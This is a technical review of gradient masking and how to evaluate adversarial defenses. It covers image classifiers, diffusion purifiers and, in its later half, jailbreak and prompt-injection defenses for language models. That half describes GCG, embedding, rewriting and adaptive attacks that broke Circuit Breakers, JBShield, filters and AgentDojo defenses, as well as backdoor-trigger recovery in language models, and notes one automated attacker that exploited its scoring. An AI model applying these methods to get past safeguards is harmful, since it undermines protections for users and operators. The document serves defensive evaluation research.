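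The first two columns of results in the table come from Pintor's team and the last three from Gomes. The APGD figure is the lower of the two losses.

| Model's first author | Images on which unbounded APGD failed, of 10 (cross-entropy, DLR) | APGD at 8/255 (%) | Unbounded PGD (%) | PGD at 16/255 (%) | AutoAttack at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 4, 3 | 55 | 0.0 | 33.0 | 57.0 |
| Sehwag | 4, 4 | 57 | 0.0 | 31.0 | 54.5 |
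| Wu | 4, 3 | 59 | 0.0 | 34.5 | 57.0 |
| Ding | 2, 2 | 47 | – | – | – |
| Rebuffi | 4, 5 | 64 | – | – | – |
| Stutz | 10, 10 | 90 | – | – | – |

Chance almost certainly doesn't explain the conflict. If Gomes attacked about 200 images and none survived, the true failure rate of that attack is probably below 1.5%. At that rate, three or more failures in ten images would occur about once in 2,700 tries. The two attacks must have differed in some way that affected their results, and since PGD succeeded, an attacker can use gradients to find inputs that these three models misclassify.

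The most likely difference is the step size. Gomes used plain PGD, while APGD normally sets its first step from the budget and shrinks the step when progress stalls. An unbounded run has no budget, so the evaluator has to choose the step another way, and neither paper gives the value used. If APGD kept steps meant for 8/255, it may have stopped too early. The failure counts fit this explanation, because three or four images in ten survived, about as many as survived Gomes's PGD at 16/255. Steps as large as the whole pixel range could also fail, because they would turn pixels black or white at once and then jump between such images.

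The pixel limits may differ too. The pseudocode from Pintor and colleagues drops the projection entirely, which would let pixel values leave the range from 0 to 1, although their text mentions only an unlimited perturbation budget.

Their other results suggest that the models did not cause the warning. On another adversarially trained network, they ran plain PGD with 100 steps of 0.03, enough to cross the pixel range three times, and the unbounded test gave no warning.

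An attack that stalls without a perturbation limit might also stall within 8/255, so the reported accuracies could still be too high. The three shared models show little sign of this. Their AutoAttack and APGD figures agree to within about 3 points, which is less than the sampling error, and SPSA did worse than PGD on all three, by 2.5 to 8.5 points. Five of the six models come from RobustBench, whose automatic flag had been triggered only by k-WTA when Croce and colleagues described it. A better attack may lower these accuracies by a few points, but the unbounded failures look like false alarms about masking for Carmon, Sehwag and Wu, and probably for Ding and Rebuffi.

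Fixed thresholds can also raise false alarms. Talluri used a gradient-length threshold that flagged the two least robust of ten RobustBench models, but did not run a stronger attack to check whether masking had inflated their accuracy. For one of them, Wong2020Fast, Gomes's attacks produced accuracies in the expected order: 60.0% under SPSA, 55.0% under FGSM, 49.5% under PGD and 0.0% under unbounded PGD.

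### What "100% success" means when a model can refuse

The Stutz model needs separate treatment because unbounded attacks on it failed on all ten images with both losses. Its training method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, teaches the network to give low confidence on altered images so that the system can reject low-confidence inputs.

The gray-square argument for the unbounded test fails here because the system can reject the square. The attacker can still swap in another picture, as long as the system accepts one genuine cat picture and one genuine dog picture and labels both correctly. An unbounded attack should therefore still reach 100% success, where success means a wrong answer that the system accepts.

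Following gradients may not lead an attack to an adversarial example, even when one exists. As the attack moves away from a cat photograph, it may enter a region where the network spreads its confidence almost evenly over ten classes. The cross-entropy loss is about 2.3 throughout such a region, so its gradient gives the attack no useful direction. An evaluator can avoid the problem by starting from a dog photograph that the defense accepts, as the Boundary Attack would.

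Rejections also make the accuracy figure ambiguous. Suppose a system receives 100 attacked images, rejects 65, labels 30 correctly and labels 5 wrongly. Its robust accuracy is 95% if rejections count as successes for the defense, 30% if they count as failures, and 86% if the evaluator leaves them out. The right choice depends on the use. Counting rejections as successes makes sense for a face-unlock system, which should reject an altered photograph, but not for a traffic-sign reader, which still has to identify an altered sign.

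Pintor and colleagues do not say how they scored rejections for this model. Its 90% accuracy at 8/255 is 26 points above the next highest, and a standard APGD attack is not designed to make the system accept its wrong answers instead of rejecting them. The alarm is worth following up with an attack that raises the model's confidence in one wrong class.

### Two points on a hundred images

Sampling noise can produce a warning sign by itself. Gomes trained a model on PGD examples at 16/255 and attacked it at 8/255. Its accuracy was 36.0% under SPSA and 38.0% under PGD, so the black-box attack beat the white-box one. The size of the likely error follows from the accuracy p and the number of images n:

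standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If Gomes ran SPSA on 100 images and PGD on 200, as the rounding of the results suggests, the standard errors are 4.8 and 3.4 points. For two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 5.9 points, three times the gap. The gap would have to be about 12 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Detecting a true 2-point gap with separate samples would take about 4,700 images per attack.

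SPSA also led PGD by 2 points on training images, where accuracy was 43.0% under SPSA and 45.0% under PGD. Pooling the two sets leaves the gap at 2 points with a standard error of about 4, so the repetition adds little evidence that the lead is real. The model's other results all suggest sound gradients. At 16/255, PGD was 7 points stronger than SPSA on the test images, which is the usual order, and the model's FGSM–PGD similarity of 0.79 was the highest of all 25 models.

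This calculation compares averages, so an image-by-image comparison could still show that PGD missed some adversarial examples. One or two such images would be weak evidence of masking, since PGD misses a few on almost any robust model. Here AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 33.0%, so PGD had missed adversarial examples for about 5% of the images.

### Wrong gradients for diffusion purifiers

A coding mistake can inflate the results for a whole family of defenses. This happened with diffusion-based purifiers such as DiffPure, which adds noise to a CIFAR-10 image and then removes it in 100 small steps. Computing an exact gradient normally requires storing the intermediate values of every step, which takes too much memory, so researchers have used either approximations or checkpointing. Checkpointing saves only the image after each step and recomputes everything else on the backward pass. It gives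 the right gradient only if the recomputation repeats the forward pass exactly.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found that earlier implementations broke this condition or left out part of the gradient. The paper measured how far a faulty gradient g′ is from the correct gradient g, using one CIFAR-10 image per comparison.

| Mistake | Effect | Relative error, ‖g − g′‖/‖g‖ |
|---|---|---|
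| Time values rounded differently on the backward pass | The diffusion model receives slightly wrong times | About 1 |
| Guidance left out | GDMP, a purifier that compares its work with the input at each step, loses part of its gradient | Over 10,000 |
| Mismatched step lengths | The backward pass takes longer steps than the forward pass did | About 1 |
| Convolution routine that varies between passes | Tiny numerical differences | 0.00007 |

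A relative error of about 1 doesn't show that the faulty gradient is nearly at right angles to the correct one, as Kassis and colleagues interpret it. Replacing the gradient with zeros gives a relative error of 1, and so does a gradient of the correct length that is 60 degrees off, which would still help an attacker. Accuracy under attack is a better measure of the damage.

The next table gives robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when the evaluator purifies and classifies each final image once. The "adjoint" method approximates the gradient by solving a second equation backward, and the "surrogate" method uses fewer, longer purification steps during the attack.

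| Gradient | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 70.64 | – |
| Earlier checkpointing | 62.11 | – |
| DiffAttack | 46.88 | – |
| BPDA | – | 75.59 |
| Surrogate | 48.28 | 24.53 |
| Corrected checkpointing | 48.05 | 19.53 |

The 62.11% comes from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024). The corrected gradient lowered it by 14 points with only ten attack steps. However, two earlier attacks had already reached 47% to 48%, so for DiffPure the correction explains one inflated result but does not improve on the best known attack. There was a clue in the published numbers, where the approximate surrogate method beat a supposedly exact gradient.

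BPDA does poorly on GDMP for a different reason. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how much several purifiers change clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression return something close to the input, so BPDA can approximate them with the identity function, but diffusion purifiers such as GDMP change the image too much for that approximation to work.

Testing each attacked image only once also inflated the results. Suppose an altered image fools the classifier on 30% of purifications. A single test misses it 70% of the time. In ten tests, the classifier is wrong at least once 97% of the time, but wrong five or more times only 15% of the time. Kassis and colleagues report both worst-of-ten accuracy, where one wrong answer counts as a failure, and majority-vote accuracy. For DiffPure with a larger classifier, worst-of-ten accuracy was 36.91% under an earlier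 attack and 17.19% under an attack using the corrected gradient. Majority-vote accuracy under the corrected attack was 39.45%. On GDMP, worst-of-ten accuracy fell from 31.05% to 7.03%.

MimicDiffusion had the largest drop. It builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its designers computed a gradient that omitted the guidance path, the only way the attacker's changes could affect the answer. Its reported accuracy of 92.67% fell to 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 purifications, and to 2.73% when any wrong answer counted as a failure.

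Researchers had often attributed purification's robustness to vanishing or exploding gradients, which would be masking. If the software computed the wrong gradient, the failures are little evidence about the model's real gradient, and the corrected gradient was useful. Judging by the 39.45%, randomness still gives the defense some protection. Kassis and colleagues reduced that figure to 3.13% with smooth changes spread over many neighboring pixels, and *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard purifiers scored 0.0% under the same attack. But this attack limits how different the image looks, not how much each pixel changes, so it cannot show that 39.45% is too high at 8/255.

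Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, instead attribute the earlier failures to averaging the gradient over all purifications, which they argue weakens the attack. They propose concentrating on the purifications that are easiest to fool. Kassis and colleagues reran this attack with corrected gradients. Under a majority vote, it beat the ordinary attack on DiffPure by only three images in 256 and did worse on GDMP. When one wrong answer in ten was enough, it left 10.16% accuracy on DiffPure, against 17.19% for the ordinary attack, a difference of 18 images. Kassis and colleagues treat this difference as random variation, but it is about 2.3 standard errors, so choosing the weak purifications may help an attacker who needs only one success.

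### Telling the causes apart

An evaluator can distinguish most of these causes by making four changes to the attack. Each result is easier to interpret if the changes are made in order and on the same images.

1. **More steps.** Double the number of steps and try several step sizes. If the warning sign disappears, the attack had not finished. Randomized defenses also need more draws per step. Kassis and colleagues found that the gradient of a purifier kept getting steadier up to about 64 draws, while earlier attacks typically used 10 to 20. *ADBM* (2024) likewise judged earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient, and raised both numbers.
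2. **The undefended model.** Run the same code with the same settings on the classifier without its defense. Accuracy should fall to about 0% at the usual budgets, and if it does not, the fault is in the code or the settings. An adversarially trained model makes a harder second check. Unbounded APGD with cross-entropy raised no flag on the ensemble diversity defense, which has almost no robustness, but it failed on all six robust models.
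3. **Fixed randomness.** Fix the defense's random draws, as for the loss-surface plots, and let the attacker know them. If the attack now succeeds, randomness was the obstacle. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* used this test to argue that purifiers rely on randomness to evade attacks and do not remove the adversarial changes. If the attack still fails, the gradient may be wrong. With checkpointing, the evaluator can compare each recomputed image with the one saved on the forward pass, and any difference reveals a mistake.
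4. **Another loss.** On deep neural rejection, the defense with an extra class for suspicious inputs, Pintor and colleagues measured 20% accuracy under APGD with the DLR loss and 2% with cross-entropy. Far from the training images, the defense gives every class nearly the same score. The denominator of the DLR loss is then close to zero, and the attack stalls. If a new loss succeeds, the old loss was hiding the adversarial examples.

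A deterministic defense does not need the third step. If the warning sign remains after every applicable change, and the gradient matches a finite-difference check, masking becomes the most likely explanation, and the evaluator has to design an attack specific to that defense.

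## Do the checks carry over to defenses against jailbreaks?

Companies train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. Prompt injection is a related attack in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as an email or web page, and the model follows them.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), a study of jailbreak detection in long conversations, sorts jailbreak defenses by where they intervene. Training defenses change the model itself so that it resists attacks. Filters check the prompt before the model sees it, or the response before the user does, often with a second model that recognizes harmful text. Other detectors search the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute, for patterns that accompany harmful requests.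 Some developers add protective instructions to the prompt.

The argument behind the five warning signs, that an attacker with more options should never do worse, still applies to all of these. But a failed gradient attack is weaker evidence of masking on text, where such attacks often fail even when nothing is masking the gradient, than on images, where they work so well that failure suggests masking.

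### Why gradients help less with text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a list of numbers, the token's embedding. The gradient shows how the loss would change if those numbers moved slightly, but a user cannot move them slightly. The user can only replace the token with another one, whose embedding may be far away. For one such swap, the gradient gives this estimate:

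change in loss ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∇L

e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the two tokens. This is a linear estimate, like FGSM's, over a distance that the vocabulary fixes. Gradient search on text therefore uses it only to shortlist swaps, then runs the model to see which of them help. The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 2% of the work of choosing each swap to computing the gradient and the rest to trying out candidates.

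Jailbreak attackers aren't limited to small-norm changes either. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 keeps a photograph recognizable, so people still agree on its label. A jailbreaker can rewrite the whole request, add pages of text or spread the request over a conversation.

Some checks don't carry over to text attacks. The one-step test has no counterpart because a text attack can't use its full budget in a single step. A plot of the loss around a prompt mostly shows points that don't correspond to any token, so a smooth surface does not mean that the gradient ranks token swaps well. Measurements such as FGSM–PGD similarity have the same problem. A finite-difference check on the embeddings still works, but it tests only whether the software computes the gradient correctly.

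In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call current gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend searching over text directly.

### Cases with a known solution

The planted-weakness test carries over best, and researchers applied it to text early. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) ran two existing gradient-based text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, a chat model tuned to avoid toxic output. Even when allowed to change 30 tokens, the attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time, either because Vicuna was robust or because the attacks were weak.

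To find out which, they borrowed the idea behind the binarization test and built cases that were certain to have a solution. They put up to a million different token sequences in front of each passage of text and recorded which word GPT-2, a small older model, predicted next. Nearly all the sequences left the prediction unchanged, but about one in a million produced a rare word. The attack then had to find any sequence that produced that word. The table gives the share of cases solved (%) when the attack could use as many tokens as the known solution, or several times as many.

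| Tokens allowed | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the known solution | 100 | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 times as many | 100 | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| 5 times as many | 100 | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| 10 times as many | 100 | 30.6 | 9.5 |

Since one random sequence in a million works, about 118,000 random tries would solve 11.1% of the cases, the same share as ARCA. An attack this weak could not have shown that Vicuna was robust. The test also does not show whether Vicuna was vulnerable, because brute force took too much compute on any model larger than GPT-2. The test was harder than the task the two attacks were designed for, since the attacker did not control the tokens just before the model's answer.

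Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would break aligned models, and they were right. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments, GCG jailbroke a 7-billion-parameter chat model on 73% of harmful requests.

A backdoor is a more recent kind of planted weakness, in which an attacker trains a model to misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and tested whether a defender could recover the trigger. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered it, but trying about 24,000 tokens one at a time ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 configurations and among the top three in 17.

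Random search beating a gradient attack is one of the five warning signs, but here it is weak evidence about the gradient, because the researchers had put the trigger in the look-up's list and tried every token in the right position. The gradient methods also found other prompts that jailbroke the models. Those runs would have passed the binarization test, which counts any adversarial example as a success. Some of the models were too easy to fool for the test to mean much. On one of them, 97% of random tokens changed a safety classifier's answer. In other models the backdoor failed, with the trigger working as little as 5% of the time.

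*ToxScreen* therefore measures how well a defender can find one hidden phrase. But an attack can fail to find that phrase and still be strong enough to test a jailbreak defense.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) adds a safeguard against methods that pass by chance. It trains the model on the trigger and on decoy phrases that have similar wording but produce harmless behavior. A method passes only if its top candidate is one of the trigger's own tokens. The method tested in the paper analyzes the model's weights rather than attacking the model through its inputs.

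*AutoRedClaw* (2026) screens test cases for agents, which are models that act through software tools. It treats a case as feasible if an attack succeeds on a capable probe model, and it discards any case where the success condition already holds before the agent starts. Without this screening, impossible cases would make every defense look better. But a case that is feasible on the probe model may be impossible on the defended one.

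None of these 2026 tests is a true equivalent of the binarization test. For that, an evaluator would have to plant a weakness behind a jailbreak defense, leave the defense in place, and rerun the defense designers' own attack.

### Black-box attacks that win on undefended models

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared GCG with two attacks that use no gradients. In the rewriting attack, a second language model revises the request after each refusal. The template attack puts the request into one of eight known templates that disguise it. The table gives success rates (%) after ten steps on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark.

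| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 8B, before any chat or safety training | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tulu3 8B, after its final training stage | 54 | 79 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73 | 97 | 94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 98 | 86 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 67 | 75 | 83 |

Gradient search did not beat either alternative on any of the nine models that faced all three attacks, and it did worse than both on seven. Only the last model in the table had extra training specifically for safety. If the rule for images applied, an evaluator would suspect masking in nearly all of the nine models.

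GCG normally takes about 500 steps, so the attack had probably not finished after ten. More steps would require even more computation, though. To succeed on half the requests against the fully trained Tulu3, gradient search needed about 504 trillion arithmetic operations per request, compared with 72 trillion for rewriting and 26 trillion for templates.

An evaluator who ran only gradient search would also overestimate how much model size improves robustness. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the computation needed to reach 50% success rose 20-fold for gradient search but less than threefold for templates.

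Part of the check still works if we also run the same attacks on the model without its defense. If the defense masks gradients, gradient search should fall further behind the black-box attacks when the defense is added. The two Qwen3 models allow a rough version of this comparison. Gradient search trailed the best black-box attack by 62 points on the ordinary model and by 16 on the one with extra safety training, the opposite of what masking would produce. This is only weak evidence that the training left the gradients usable, because it comes from a single pair of models and ten steps.

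The same pair shows that gradient search alone ranks models poorly. The extra safety training nearly doubled GCG's success rate but lowered the rewriting attack's by 23 points.

### Longer inputs and more attempts

For text, a larger attack budget can mean more tokens, more queries or more computation. A larger budget should never help the defender. As expected, ARCA's success in the known-solution test rose with every increase in tokens.

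Attempts matter more than most reported results suggest. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100, and 99% after 500. A defense that blocks 99% of attempts may therefore stop a casual user but hardly slow a persistent one, and a published success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

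Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of requests broken against the computation spent. They count a request as broken once any step has succeeded, so their curves can never fall. This is the right way to describe an attacker, but it removes the check on the curve's direction, as it does when image evaluators carry successes forward.

The check on the end point is also weaker, because an unlimited text attack isn't guaranteed to succeed. The model may not know the dangerous information, or it may refuse whatever the wording. A person could have the model repeat forbidden text pasted into the prompt, which might count as a harmful response even though the person learned nothing. So a curve that levels off below 100% is a reason to try a different attack, but it doesn't prove that the first one failed.

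In Nasr and colleagues' study, attacks usually stalled because of their own limitations, not the strength of the defense. They gave an automated search up to 800 queries per scenario, and it mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200. On the 29 scenarios that both the search and human contestants attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and in every scenario at least one contestant succeeded.

### Attacks on the embeddings

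In the closest match to an unbounded image attack, the attacker chooses the embeddings directly instead of the tokens. The attacker can then follow the gradient in small steps, as PGD does. With no limit on the embedding values, this attack should nearly always succeed.

That expectation exposed a problem in the evaluation of Circuit Breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful content to stop the model from finishing a harmful answer. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced the method and included an embedding attack among its tests. The attack succeeded on 15.7% of requests for one model and 9.6% for another. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, thought these rates were too low for an attack without limits, so they changed the attack in three ways, without tuning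 any settings. The table gives success rates (%).

| Embedding attack | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| Different optimizer and starting point | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| Also checking 20 responses per request | 100 | 100 |

The original optimizer was very sensitive to its step size. The starting point mattered because the old attack could produce the agreeable opening it optimized for and still get meaningless text from the model. The attack's loss didn't match the attacker's aim, much like the mismatches that inflated results for image detectors. The last row also loosens the definition of success to one harmful response in 20, but a real attacker could try 20 times too.

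The embedding attack's 100% success rate showed that the original evaluation of Circuit Breakers was faulty. It left open how the defense would do against text, so it should not count as a jailbreak rate. Schwinn and Geisler call the attack unrealistically strong for proprietary models, whose users can send only text. It is a realistic threat for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can feed in any embeddings they choose. The attack also reached 100% on three models without Circuit Breakers.

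Nasr and colleagues supplied that evidence the following year, when they jailbroke Circuit Breakers on 100% of HarmBench requests using text alone. Their attacker was a language model that improved through reinforcement learning as it interacted with the defended system.

Images are a continuous input that ordinary users do control. In the 2023 study, Carlini and colleagues also attacked open models that accept pictures along with text. PGD on the pixels produced the toxic output they wanted every time on all four models, with only small changes to the images. A system that lets users upload pictures is directly exposed to this attack, so the checks for image classifiers apply to its image input with little adjustment.

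### Who decides that an attack worked?

When an attack makes a model misclassify an image, the wrong label is enough to show that the attack worked. Checking a jailbreak requires deciding whether the response was harmful, and researchers usually leave this to an automated judge, either a classifier trained for the job or a general language model.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with the majority votes of people on 596 responses. A judge's precision is the share of responses it calls harmful that really are, and its recall is the share of harmful responses that it catches. The trained classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general language models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94 but recall anywhere from 0.06 to 0.65. The success rate that a judge reports follows from these two numbers:

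reported rate = true rate × recall / precision

If an attack succeeds on 40% of requests and the judges perform as they did in this study, the measured success rate would be about 47% with the trained classifier, about 30% with the language model that had the highest recall, and about 3% with the one that had the lowest. Changing the judge alone could therefore make a weak defense look nearly perfect.

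*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results for automated judges. It collected human labels for 6,642 responses that one judge had called harmful, and people agreed in only 1,437 cases, or about 22%. On a balanced sample of these responses, other judges were on average only slightly better than chance. The sample makes judges look worse than they usually are, because it leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge gets right. The other study may make its trained classifier look better than it is, because its 596 responses came from that classifier's own validation set.

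The more responses an attack samples, the more likely it is that a judge's error will be counted as a success. One attack in the *Coin Flip* study could sample up to 10,000 responses per request. If a judge wrongly calls one harmless response in 10,000 harmful, an attack that samples that many will appear to succeed on about 63% of requests even if every response is harmless. In one of the study's comparisons, the sampling attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for the judge's precision.

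Black-box attacks tend to make many attempts, so they can beat gradient search by finding responses that fool the judge. A black-box attack that outperforms gradient search is therefore a less reliable warning sign of gradient masking here. A fallible judge makes successful attacks ambiguous as well as failed ones, whereas on images a successful attack is conclusive.

Reading the responses is the obvious remedy and need not take long. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 responses that their judge had counted as successes and found one mistake, then read 20 that it had counted as failures and found three real successes. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. Their automated attacker had also learned to exploit the scoring on one defense, earning high scores without doing what they wanted.

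### Twelve defenses against adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses, most with reported attack success close to zero. The original evaluations had used either fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose optimization not tailored to the defense. The team instead used adaptive attacks, choosing a method for each defense.

They evaluated eight of the defenses with a search in which one language model proposes attacks and another scores them. They ran it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as email and travel booking while an attacker tries to divert it with a prompt injection. The table gives attack success (%) for seven of the eight on two models, under a fixed attack and under the search. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with the defense in place.

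| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 | 39 |
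| PromptGuard (filter) | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON (reruns the agent with a different request) | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 | 58 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so a defense that did nothing would have scored perfectly against it. Evaluators should report a 0% attack success rate alongside the rate on the undefended model, just as they should test a black-box attack on an undefended network when evaluating an image defense.

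The five defenses that are not in the table did no better. The search succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a training defense with a reported attack success rate of 2%. The attacks succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO, which adds an optimized protective prompt, and in every case tried against StruQ, another training defense. The success rate against Circuit Breakers was 100%. Data Sentinel, which hides a secret key in a test prompt and checks whether the model still repeats it, was originally reported to miss almost no attacks, but the new attack got past it every time.

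The team used gradients only against RPO, where gradient search did nearly as well as reinforcement learning (96% against 98%). This is hard to reconcile with gradient masking. Most of the original attack failures can be explained without masking, since attacks that aren't adapted to a defense can fail for simpler reasons.

Nasr and colleagues write that the defenses based on added instructions offer no improvement over an undefended model, but in their own table Spotlighting cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. That gap is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of 80 test cases, although they ran the search only once per case and say that its results vary a lot between runs. They are probably right to expect that a larger budget would close the gap, but they did not test this.

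As expected, the search succeeded more often when it had a description of the defense. Against MELON on a Llama model, its success rate was 76% without a description and 95% with a full one.

The team left out agents that plan all their actions before reading any outside data. Injected text cannot change an existing plan, so the attacks were bound to fail against these agents in most of the chosen scenarios. Such failures reflect real protection, although this design suits fewer tasks.

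More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. Together, they broke all 29 scenarios that the search was also run on, sometimes with far fewer queries. This comparison favors the contestants, since up to several hundred people tried each scenario while the search had one run. Three contestants attempted all 29 alone. One had a success rate of 75%, above the search's 69%, and the other two did worse than the search.

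In the competition, 17 of 30 pairings of a model with a defense had a higher success rate per submission with the defense than without it. For one filter on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. These results are weak evidence that the defenses backfired, because the success rate per submission depends at least as much on the contestants as on the defense. A filter is unlikely to make a model that much easier to attack. More likely, different people attacked the model with and without the filter, and those who succeeded kept submitting because the prizes rewarded ever shorter attacks.

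Automated attackers have improved since then. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an OpenAI model trained by self-play to attack other models. It had some success against every model it trained with, and it succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. Its developers still expect that people may find kinds of attack that it misses.

### A detector that the standard attack could not beat

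JBShield flags a prompt only if the model's activations contain both a signal that accompanies harmful requests and one that accompanies jailbreaks. Its designers reported 0% attack success on Llama 3 8B, even for a version of GCG they had adapted to the defense. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) note that the designers did not describe the adapted attack in detail, and say they found no code for it.

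In Derya and Sunar's trials, ordinary GCG could not get past the detector either. An attack that only weakened the model's tendency to refuse did little better, with 6.1% success in its main configuration and 1% to 3% in the others. An attack that only lowered the detector's signals reached 50% at best, because about half of the prompts that escaped detection produced nothing harmful. An attack that did both reached 53.4% and averaged 46.2% over five configurations. It evaded the detector by suppressing one of its two signals, while the other stayed fully active.

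These percentages count only the prompts for which the search produced a candidate attack. In the strongest configuration, that was 88 of 100, so the attack succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests. Against JBShield's second component, which adjusts the model's activations during the response, the attack's success rate reached 30.7%.

The earlier attacks on JBShield did badly because of their objective. The gradients became useful as soon as the loss included the detector, so JBShield was not masking them. Evaluations of image defenses that combined a classifier with a detector had the same problem, and comparing standard attacks would have missed it in both settings. On JBShield, ordinary GCG, the refusal attack and the original adapted attack all did badly, so their results looked consistent.

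Derya and Sunar then propose their own detector, which follows the refusal signal across several layers. Their best adaptive attack on it succeeds 7% of the time and takes 13 times as much computation. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the defense's own designers, as JBShield's 0% did, and it needs an outside test before anyone relies on it.

### Language models that do mask their gradients

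*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of models that run on phones and other small devices, describes something close to gradient masking in the original sense. It applies the term to heavy quantization, which rounds a network's numbers to a few levels to save memory. As with the rounding in SABRE, this leaves a gradient attack with little or no gradient to follow. The survey calls the apparent protection a false sense of security, because attackers can use black-box search or build the attack on a full-precision copy and transfer it to the quantized model.

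Whether rounding masks gradients depends on what the developer rounds. If only the stored weights are rounded, the output is still a smooth function of the embeddings, so its gradient stays usable. Rounding the activations makes the gradient zero, but an evaluator can then use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

The second case is deliberate. *Snare* (2026) introduces TrapSuffix, a training method that reshapes the loss so that a gradient search for jailbreaks either ends in a harmless local minimum or produces text with a recognizable fingerprint. Diverting the search into harmless minima is close to the definition of gradient masking, because it makes one kind of attack fail without preventing other jailbreaks. The fingerprint could separately help a company detect and trace attacks that do succeed. The honeypot defense, a similar idea for images, was among the 13 defenses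 that Zimmermann and colleagues examined, and it proved much weaker than its designers had claimed.

Gradient search is the least informative test of a defense like TrapSuffix, because the designers trained the model to defeat it. An evaluator would learn more from prompt-rewriting attacks and human testers. If the defense only misleads the gradient, both should succeed about as often with the trap as without it.
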